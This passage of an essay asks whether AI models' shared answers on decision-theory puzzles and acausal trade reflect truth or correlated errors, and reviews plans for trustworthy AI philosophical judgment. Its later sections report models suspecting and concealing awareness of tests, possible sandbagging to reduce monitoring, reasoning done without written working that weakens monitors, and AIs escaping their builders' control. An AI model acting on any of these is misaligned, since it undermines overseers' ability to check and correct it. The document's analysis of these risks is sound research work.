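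The survey also included the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. Thirders answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. All seven models answered one third. Thirders reason much like people who favour theories on which more observers share their situation. Following that rule could change which distant civilisations an AI tries to help.

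Philosophers are far less united. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, among 100 philosophers of language, 47% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 25% favoured taking one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that rational players would defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

The models also agree on other philosophical questions. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave the whole PhilPapers survey to a variety of models and found that they often agreed with each other where philosophers did not. This surprised him, since companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different.

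Some of the agreement is shallow. The 2026 survey also asked the models what they would do if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so EDT and FDT recommend both boxes, as CDT does. DeepSeek switched to two boxes after doing this calculation. Grok got nearly the same figures but still chose one box. Both models had chosen one box in the original problem, but evidently for different reasons.

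Cooper found a DTBench question structured like the smoking lesion problem. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking. This is only one question, but it suggests that a model can give the usual answer to a famous puzzle without being able to apply the reasoning to a similar one.

### Why they might agree

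The models may agree because they reason well and the answers are right. More capable models lean further away from causal decision theory. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that one third is the right answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, and if people can know such things, models might too. But if this explanation is correct, most decision theorists are wrong about Newcomb's problem after years of study, while models that nobody trained on the question got it right.

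There is also some evidence that models defer to whoever they think the relevant experts are. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took two boxes when the prompt only posed Newcomb's problem, and one box when the prompt also told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. FDT recommends one box in both cases, so Fable's stated preference for FDT did not determine its choice.

The models may also agree because they learned from the same text. In 2025, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* reported an earlier survey in which every model took one box, though none mentioned FDT or UDT. A commenter noticed that some of them called the predictor "Omega" and framed the problem as CDT against EDT, as people do on LessWrong. Freeborn found that the models' views resembled those of "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists.

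Companies also imitate each other. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* suggests that a slight bias in one company's model could spread as rivals try to copy its success, perhaps by training on its outputs (distillation). Training after a model has learned to predict text could also make models more alike if companies use similar methods. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and alive. The version that had only learned to predict text scored within the human range. The version that had also gone through Meta's later training scored lower, close to eight models from six other companies.

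All of these explanations could be partly right. But only the first gives people a reason to believe the models' answer.

### When a majority is worth more than one judge

The usual case for trusting agreement rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of judges choosing between two answers. If the judges are equally reliable, are right more often than wrong, and vote independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of judges grows.

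Suppose 101 independent judges are each right 70% of the time. Their majority will be wrong about once in 77,000 questions. If instead all 101 learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer, their majority will be right 70% of the time.

AI systems could also share an error on only some questions. Suppose each system has an 85% chance of being right on 80% of questions, but an attractive fallacy lowers this to 10% on the rest. Each system is still right 70% of the time overall.

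| How the 101 judges make mistakes | Each judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 99.999% |
| Together, on a fifth of questions | 70% | 80% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% |

Adding more judges would not raise the 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being wrong approaches the probability that something they share has made each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

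People who see only the votes cannot be sure which row applies, but a unanimous vote is some evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* gives a formula for independent advisers, which the 2026 paper applies to votes of any margin. If each adviser is right with probability p and the majority leads by d votes, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). For seven unanimous advisers who are each right 70% of the time, that probability is 99.7%.

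But seven such advisers would be unanimous only about 8% of the time if they were independent, and always if they shared one source. If these two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a unanimous vote should leave people about 92% sure that the advisers share a source, and only 72% sure that the answer is right. Unanimity would be more reassuring on an easy question, where every adviser is almost certain to be right, but the disagreement among human experts suggests that Newcomb's problem is not easy.

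### How independent current models are

A hundred identical answers from one model should not count as a hundred independent judgments, because the same training produced all of them. Asking another company's model only partly solves this, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

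These shared errors can make a majority less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often selected a wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority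 of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may only have been disagreements with human readers.

The strongest models do not make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority of three independent judges who were each right 92% of the time would be right about 98% of the time, but the majority of these three models was right only 93.3% of the time. The average correlation between the three models' errors was 0.56. If that held for a panel of 101 models, the panel would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent judges.

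This might be because some questions are hard for every judge. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult weaker models found each question, the correlation among leading models barely changed on that dataset. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three strongest models alone. A panel can therefore be more independent, and easier to learn from, without being more accurate.

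*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement across models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to grade each step. But on 4 of 198 science questions, every model gave the same wrong answer, each time because of a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting enthalpy per mole.

An error rate of 2% is low, but these questions have known answers, so developers can train models to get them right. The choice between EDT and FDT has no known answer to train on. If models share a habit of treating every correlation as a reason to act, their training might not remove it. The measurements show that answers from different companies' models should not count as independent evidence, though they do not show how often models are wrong together about decision theory.

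### Convergence among mature AIs

Some people hope that AIs much more advanced than today's will converge everywhere on one decision theory. Their choices would then be correlated, which could let them coordinate on fair bargains without contact. Agreement would be useful for this purpose whether or not the theory was true, just as it is useful for everyone to drive on the same side of the road.

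The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects agreement about norms to matter more than individual trades. Critch argues that two civilisations would waste resources by simulating each other, since each simulation would have to contain the other's simulation, and so on. They could instead reason about what civilisations in general would agree to. Critch thinks human moral philosophy already does a very rough version of this, and that respect for boundaries is a likely result. Such a norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth or sending copies of themselves here.

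This may sound circular, since each party would keep a norm only because the others do. Critch's answer uses a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the claim that every party keeps the norm. Suppose everyone knows that the parties will keep it if they can prove the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". The argument then goes as follows:

1. If x is provable, then so is the statement, because it follows from x.
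2. If the statement is provable, the parties keep the norm, so x is true.
3. Together, these steps prove the statement itself: if x is provable, then x is true.
4. The parties can therefore prove what they required, so they keep the norm.

The lemma shows how parties could agree without an endless regress, but it works for any x, so parties with the same attitude towards a cruel norm would end up keeping that norm. Their agreement would be stable without being good. Critch also does not claim that AIs would automatically discover or obey acausal norms.

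Dai asked Critch why civilisations would settle on norms instead of working out their ultimate values and merging them into one set of goals. Critch replied that merging is risky because a partner could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share, so the parties would first need rules about how and when to merge. Dai also pointed out that much of an acausal economy might consist of AIs that had escaped the control of the civilisations that built them, which would make its norms even harder to predict.

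Agreement among AIs on Earth is weak evidence about acausal questions, since they all learned from the writings of one species. A distant civilisation's AIs would have learned from something else. If every model on Earth endorsed functional decision theory because LessWrong users did, we would learn almost nothing about whether minds elsewhere endorse it.

Even a shared decision theory might not be enough. DiGiovanni points out that agents with limited computing power may aim to follow the same theory but use different procedures, and it is unclear how strongly their choices would then be correlated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gives a small-scale example. Researchers told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. As the score rose, six switched from defecting to always cooperating, completing the switch somewhere between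 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of attempts at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

Some of the models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. They then had to decide what the partner would do otherwise. Most often they assumed that it would defect, but a few times they assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. Take the twin prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with a similarity of 60%:

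| What a dissimilar partner does | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 0.2 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Does the opposite | 0.2 | 0.8 | Defect |

Two agents could both accept EDT, agree on the similarity score and still make different choices. The one that cooperated would lose a point to the other.

### An option that a whole field missed

Agreement can also be misleading because everyone is choosing from the same incomplete list of theories. In the comments on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson argued that people can be confident that acausal trade happens without solving decision theory, just as they can know that murder is wrong without solving ethics. Someone who had thought long enough about the possible theories might find that many plausible ones support it. Dai would not trust such a conclusion, because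 humans are bad at working out the full range of answers to a philosophical question. Dai noted that for the first half century of decision theory, nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating.

In the earlier coin-flip example, an updateless agent pays the predictor $100 after tails, but agents following CDT or EDT keep the money. A panel of decision theorists in 1990 would probably have agreed almost unanimously on keeping it, many of them after careful reasoning. Updatelessness may be wrong, but the panel's agreement would have shown only that none of its members had considered it.

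Davidson could reply that the discovery of updatelessness strengthened the case for acausal trade by adding another theory that favours it. That is true, but the next discovery might weaken the case. Current models learned about decision theory from people who were mostly choosing among the same few theories. If the best theory is not one of these, all the models could miss it and still agree just as they do now.

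### What would separate truth from shared error

Agreement supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is right than when it is wrong. Suppose models would have a 90% chance of agreeing on FDT if it were right, and an 80% chance if it were wrong, because they were trained on the same forum. Someone who gave FDT a 50% chance of being right should then move only to about 53% after seeing the models agree. If the chance of agreement were 20% when FDT is wrong, they should move to about 82%.

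Developers could train models without human writing about decision theory, other models' outputs, or both, then explain the theories neutrally and ask the models which they favour. This could lower the chance that the models agree by mistake.

| What developers leave out | If the models reason well | If shared text explains the agreement | If copying explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing about decision theory** | Agreement remains | Agreement weakens | Agreement remains |
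| **Other models' outputs** | Agreement remains | Agreement remains | Agreement weakens |
| **Both** | Agreement remains | Agreement weakens | Agreement weakens |

This would be expensive, and smaller models trained for the purpose might not reason well enough to be informative. The models could also pick up opinions from related subjects, such as game theory. Even if they still agreed after both changes, they might share a bias from another source, such as a training method that rewards similar habits. Kimi's shift towards CDT shows that a reward scheme can change which decision theory a model favours without any new text about that theory.

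Disguised puzzles would be an easier test to run. If models favour one box only when they recognise Newcomb's problem, they are probably repeating an answer. If they reach the corresponding answer in unfamiliar problems and give sound reasons, they are more likely to have worked it out. Researchers could also use the DTBench questions that have correct answers to check whether models that get one wrong choose the same wrong option. The best models make too few mistakes for this, but somewhat weaker models might reveal errors common to the whole group.

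A sound view should also survive irrelevant changes to a prompt. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion changed more than half of the positions models took in a survey of worldviews. Letting models discuss a question until they agree would not solve the problem. In long conversations with copies of themselves, several models drift into expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity, a pattern Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Few people would take this convergence as evidence of a spiritual truth.

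Researchers could test whether AIs can find an option everyone has missed by training models only on text written before Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. If several of them came up with updatelessness on their own, that would be some reason to think later AIs could notice gaps in today's list of theories. If none did, even after long reflection, a unanimous verdict from later AIs would deserve less trust.

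## Ways to make later judgment more trustworthy

People could try to build an AI judge that deserves trust instead of hoping that one will emerge. Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for getting AI to answer philosophical questions when nobody can verify the answers. One plan starts with the people who are best at philosophy, and the other starts with questions whose answers anyone can check.

### A ladder of graders

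In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade AIs on them, and developers modify the AIs to score better. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write, so the resulting AIs should be somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after. Graders score reasoning skill rather than agreement with their own views, although an answer that is wrong enough, such as that the Earth is flat, may still be evidence of bad reasoning.

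If each generation of AIs grades the next, how skilled they become depends on the margin between the graders' own skill and the best work they can recognise. Suppose the first graders are philosophers who have a skill of 100 and can recognise work up to 110. If the margin stays at 10, the tenth generation of AIs will have a skill of 200. If it halves with each generation, skill rises to 110, 115 and 117.5 but never passes 120. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a bit surprising if the margin abruptly disappeared, since it seems to exist in many fields. But skill would also level off if the margin shrank gradually, as in the second case.

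Mistakes can also build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and nobody recovers lost standards, the chance that the tenth generation still has them is about 60%. Its members would not notice the loss, because they would judge by the standards they inherited. In a podcast that Forethought published, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of recursive self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

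The marking rule causes more trouble in decision theory. If graders reward skill alone, brilliant defences of taking one box and of taking two will both get top marks, and the ladder could produce AIs that argue superbly for either. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that something similar may be true in ethics, where the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. If graders also mark down absurd conclusions, their own decision theory affects the marks. A convinced causal theorist may think that giving resources to civilisations one cannot affect is nearly as absurd as believing in a flat Earth.

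Bentham's Bulldog hopes that enough philosophical competence will let a reasoner see which theories are true, just as some competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true. But biologists also had fossils and breeding experiments, and decision theorists have no comparable evidence.

Developers could run several ladders and trust the AIs only on questions where the ladders agree. Agreement would be most informative if the ladders' initial graders disagreed with each other, since ladders that began with the same graders could share their errors. For example, one ladder could start with academic decision theorists and another with LessWrong users, two groups that tend to disagree about Newcomb's problem. If both ladders end with the same view, the initial graders' opinions probably did not determine it.

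### Selecting on questions with answers

The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or general approach to forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and another on simple general principles. They might also differ in how they weigh simplicity against fit with the data, or in how they extend lessons from empirical questions to other kinds. The developers would see which constitutions did best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask the AIs with those constitutions the questions whose answers nobody can check. The plan assumes that the constitutions that do best in the tested fields will also do best on these questions.

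Forecasting could already supply much of the testing. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting many kinds of events, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in a separate contest. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

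In that contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question worse than the professionals, so developers who kept only the best performers would have gained almost 12 points. But a contest of that size could establish a lead only if it exceeded about six points, because a lead of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Developers comparing similar constitutions would need many more questions. They can get these easily, because they can wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of past data and have it forecast the same events again under different instructions.

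But more questions would not help them choose between evidential and causal decision theory. A forecaster tries to report the probability that will earn the best expected score. An evidential reasoner calculates the expected score of a report by supposing that she makes it, while a causal reasoner considers only what the report would cause. The two calculations differ only if the report is evidence about something it does not cause. A forecast of an election or a company's car sales normally isn't evidence of that kind, so both reasoners would submit the same number. Neither theory has special rules for proving theorems either.

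The test would have to include Newcomb-like problems, and then the winner would depend on how the developers kept score:

| Test | Evidential reasoner | Causal reasoner | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast an election | Reports her credence | Reports her credence | Neither |
| Prove a theorem | Looks for a proof | Looks for a proof | Neither |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, with each answer scored against the same mixed group | Cooperates | Defects | Causal |
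| Twin prisoner's dilemma, with each model scored against its own copies | Cooperates | Defects | Evidential |

The third row resembles the scoring rule under which Kimi K2.6 learned to defect. Developers who preferred the fourth row would be assuming that what matters is the average results of a whole policy, which a causal theorist denies.

Testing constitutions on tasks such as forecasting might provide indirect evidence about decision theory, but the result could depend on which task developers choose. Suppose the AIs that forecast best, all trained on the same constitution, also favour EDT when asked. They may have won because their constitution taught them to treat every correlation as information, which is a good habit for predicting events. If developers had tested the AIs on designing drugs instead, the winners might have been trained to separate causes from mere correlations, and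 they might have favoured CDT. But a careful follower of either theory would do well at both tasks, since CDT allows people to predict from correlations and EDT allows them to discover that a drug does nothing. The result would then show which theory resembles the habits that the test rewards, not which theory is correct.

Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar doubt, noting that the right answers may depend on starting with the right intuitions. One reply is that a superintelligent AI should lack some human biases, such as neglecting the scale of problems too large to visualise. This could matter for ECL, which depends on very large numbers of distant agents, but it would not help an AI decide whether a correlation with those agents is a reason to act.

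Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the plans and trusting them where they agree. Agreement between the ladder and Shulman's plan would be stronger evidence than agreement between two ladders, because the ladder could inherit its graders' tastes, while winning forecasting contests doesn't depend on philosophers' approval. But both plans would probably start with models that had learned decision theory from the same writing.

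### Expert examples, oversight and transparency

Carlsmith offers several methods that developers could combine, most of which apply to any reasoning that is hard to evaluate. One is to train AIs on excellent examples of human philosophy. He especially wants examples of people who had to extend a concept to a new case while making a decision, rather than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. There may be no such examples for acausal trade. The closest substitute would be ordinary decisions in which people or AI instances had to guess what a similar agent would do without being able to ask.

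He would also train the skills that philosophy draws on, such as logic, legal analysis and the calibration of good forecasters. Developers can check many of these skills, but these have the same limit as the tests in Shulman's plan, since an AI that reasons like an excellent lawyer can argue either side of Newcomb's problem.

Experts would also grade philosophical work that they could not have produced. For work that experts cannot grade, developers would use scalable oversight, a set of techniques for helping people supervise AIs more capable than themselves. In one technique, two AIs debate a question while a person judges. This relies on the honest side having an advantage, so that a weaker judge can usually see which debater is right. On a question such as whether an agent should treat everything its choice cannot cause as fixed, the debaters could agree on every consequence of both answers.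 The judge would then have to choose between premises, and the debate would not make her choice more reliable. Debate could still help with narrower questions, such as whether an estimate of a correlation contains a mistake.

Carlsmith also suggests studying how models reflect, for instance by comparing copies that start from different decision theories. This comparison is the best of these methods for detecting bad starting points. Transparency tools would let researchers evaluate both an AI's conclusion and how it got there. A model that endorses functional decision theory to please the user may give the same replies as one that has worked through the arguments, and people could use a tool that revealed the difference to decide which endorsements to ignore.

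The simplest such tool is the reasoning that models write down before they answer, but it is becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers commonly use one AI to check another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about six. If the same is true outside mathematics, an AI could do much of its philosophical reasoning without writing it down.

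Carlsmith would use the first reasonably safe AIs to help develop all of these methods. He expects AI to become useful for experimental safety research before it becomes useful for philosophy, and that research should then make philosophical work easier to evaluate. But these AIs may already be able to manipulate the people they help. Developers can put off most delicate questions about human concepts until they have better AIs, but he worries that they can't put off the question of what counts as manipulation.

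### When a model suspects a test

All of these methods involve observing how AIs behave, and AIs increasingly suspect that they are being observed. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test before its release. A model can consider this without believing it or acting differently. But according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a judge using interpretability tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of the same model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

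Models don't always disclose when they suspect they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

A good test result can provide almost no evidence of careful reasoning if the AI suspects it is being tested. Suppose people are 70% sure that an AI will reason about bargains as carefully in practice as it does in tests. Suppose also that a careful AI always passes the test, while a careless one passes 20% of the time if it suspects nothing and 90% if it suspects a test. If the AI never suspects a test, passing should raise people's confidence to 92%. If it suspects one 96% of the time, passing should raise it only to 73%.

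The real effect may be smaller, or may even run the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how evaluators will score them. These models respected warnings about restricted actions more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But acausal trade is very different from respecting such warnings, and there are no real cases to compare with test results.

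A model might also deliberately do badly. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says a model could temporarily lower its performance during an assessment, perhaps to reduce the monitoring it faces or because it doesn't want to behave dishonestly. People might then underrate an AI's philosophical competence, not just overrate it.

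If an AI suspects it is being tested, a good answer is still evidence of its ability but only weak evidence of its dispositions. A sound new objection to an argument for ECL is just as sound if the model produced it to impress someone. Test awareness is a bigger problem when people want to know which decision theory the AI would follow once it had resources to commit.

### Keeping people as the judges

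People could use AI only for research and make the final decisions themselves. They could also leave those decisions to emulations, which are detailed copies of particular human minds running on computers. If a hundred emulations each ran at a thousand times human speed, they could do 100,000 person-years of philosophy in a year. Either approach would produce a trustworthy verdict only if human ways of reflecting reach good conclusions when given enough time and help.

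DiGiovanni's doubts about copied minds apply here, since the verdict could depend on who was chosen and on which views competition favoured in the meantime. Most academic decision theorists favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so choosing a panel of them might largely settle the verdict. DiGiovanni doesn't think these doubts rule the option out. People who have thought about the problem beforehand could persuade whoever is in charge to consult philosophically careful judges, and norms agreed early might protect those judges from competitive pressure.

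A panel might not have to agree on a decision theory. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests that if there are no moral facts, an AI should act as if it had a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold on reflection. The same could be done for decision theories. In the earlier example, helping distant civilisations was worth +6 to an evidential reasoner and −4 to a causal one. If each member's vote were weighted by how much they stood to gain or lose, the parliament would choose to help whenever evidential reasoners held more than 40% of the seats. This assumes that a unit of value means the same thing under both theories. Nobody knows what people would believe after ideal reflection, so someone would also have to predict the seat shares, and it is unclear who.

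In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality, rather than keeping humans in control. One reason is that people generally don't take expert testimony on non-empirical matters very seriously, so they might not believe an AI whose answers differed from their own, or might believe it and do nothing. This resistance would harm them if the case for acausal trade is sound, but otherwise it would protect them.

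Human judges also depend on the AI to explain the question. Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell that people would give different answers depending on how it presents the question. Such an AI would determine the verdict by choosing a wording, even if it didn't want to persuade anyone. As a partial safeguard, AIs that favour different decision theories could write separate explanations, each given to a different group of judges. If the groups reached different verdicts, the wording was probably deciding the matter. Agreement would at least show that the verdict was the same under the different explanations.

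Keeping human judges in place may also be hard. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter, Zvi opposes handing the future to AI but expects very strong pressure to do so, and complains that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". Judges who take months to consider a bargain could lose their role to anyone willing to let an AI decide in seconds. Acausal trade may be less exposed to this pressure than war or business, because a partner with no causal contact cannot attack or outcompete anyone who responds slowly.

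### An AI that recognises its own weakness

Dai's narrow path to a pause in AI development depends on the AI recognising that it is bad at philosophy and understanding why that is dangerous. The benefit of this self-knowledge can be calculated for a single bargain. In the earlier case, a sound deal gains 10, an unsound one loses 100, and people are 60% sure that the deal is sound. Their AI has a 70% chance of being right 95% of the time and a 30% chance of being right 30% of the time.

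- If the AI simply decides, the expected value is −5.27.
- If it knows only that it might be either kind of judge, it declines, and the value is 0.
- If it knows which kind it is, the good judge decides, which is worth 3.7, and the bad judge declines. The expected value is 0.7 × 3.7, or about 2.6.

An AI could recognise that it is bad at philosophy without being good at it, because it could see some of the signs without settling any philosophical question. It could notice that its copies disagree, that its verdict changes with the wording of the question, or that 70 steps of training on an unrelated scoring rule changed its opinion of CDT. An AI whose copies all made the same mistake would get no such warning, and might be the most confident judge.

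An AI that recognizes its philosophical reasoning is weak and advises a pause still needs people to act on that advice. Its developers might dismiss the warning because the AI performs so well on everything they can measure, and rival developers might continue anyway. A pause would also help with acausal trade only if somebody used the time to improve AI's philosophical reasoning. However, the AI would not need anyone else's cooperation to refuse an irrevocable bargain.

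People would have to consider whether the AI was sincere, because a misaligned AI might claim ignorance to avoid scrutiny. Still, an AI's claim to be incompetent needs less evidence than a claim to be competent, because people who wrongly believe the first usually suffer only the harm from the delay, while people who wrongly believe the second may lose everything they commit.

### Knowing when the wait is over

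A deferral period needs some way to end. One objection, raised in Forethought's conversation between Moorhouse and Bentham's Bulldog, is that people could not tell whether an AI was superhuman at philosophy, because they find it hard to evaluate philosophy above their own level. If an AI reached a conclusion that every human philosopher rejected, its reasoning might be better than theirs or subtly broken.

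Bentham's Bulldog's essay on handing off lists six things to look for before giving AIs most critical decisions: philosophical aptitude, willingness to change values, coherent preferences, sufficient intelligence, a record of good low-stakes decisions (such as those made in running a company), and strong evidence against hidden scheming. To measure philosophical aptitude, it suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether they consider AIs better than the best humans. The survey would measure philosophers' opinions of the AIs, which could differ from the AIs' actual aptitude.

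People often can't find a flaw in an argument but can see it once someone points it out. Researchers could use this to get partial evidence of superhuman skill. They could ask an AI to find errors in arguments that experts have accepted, then have the experts judge its corrections mixed with convincing but spurious ones that another AI was asked to write. If the experts accept most of the first AI's corrections and few of the spurious ones, the first AI is finding mistakes that they missed. If they accept both kinds about equally often, their approval is little evidence that a correction is right. The test works best on errors of logic, such as a hidden assumption or a step that does not follow, because someone must know which corrections are spurious.

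For acausal trade, the conditions for ending a deferral could be tied to observations like these:

| Condition | What people would have to observe |
|---|---|
| The AI finds mistakes that experts miss | One-boxers and two-boxers both accept its corrections to their own side's arguments and reject most of the spurious ones |
| Its verdict is not an accident of training | Versions trained with different texts, raters and scoring rules reach the same verdict |
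| It can overcome a bad start | Copies trained to favour CDT and copies trained to favour EDT move much closer after reflection |
| It does not act for an audience | Its choices stay the same whether or not interpretability tools show that it suspects a test |
| It knows how reliable it is | On questions with known answers, its 90% confident answers are right about 90% of the time, and it declines bargains when its copies disagree |
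| It remains open to correction | It changes its view when it meets a good new argument, but not when someone adds an irrelevant passage to the prompt |
| It has earned responsibility gradually | It has a good record on reversible decisions that mattered less |

cheema calls consistency of the fourth kind "evaluation invariance", and complains that Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2 offer little estimate of how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. Developers with access to a model's internal workings could measure this by comparing its answers to the same bargaining problem when it does and does not suspect a test.

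The second and third conditions may never hold. If there is no fact about which decision theory is correct, versions with different starting points may keep disagreeing. People could then ask the AI for a separate verdict under each theory, and check whether each theory's advocates accept the AI's account of what it implies. The deferral would end for the parts that the AI can settle. The choice of theory would return to people, who could leave the bargain alone or use something like the parliament to decide.

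How strictly to apply the conditions depends on what the bargain puts at risk. An AI that meets most of them might reasonably commit a thousandth of a civilisation's resources in a way that later judges could stop. A permanent commitment of half the resources, with the kind of lopsided stakes that required about 87% accuracy, should wait until the AI meets all of them. People should also write down the required results before testing begins, because an AI that fell short might offer a persuasive argument for relaxing them that people could not check.
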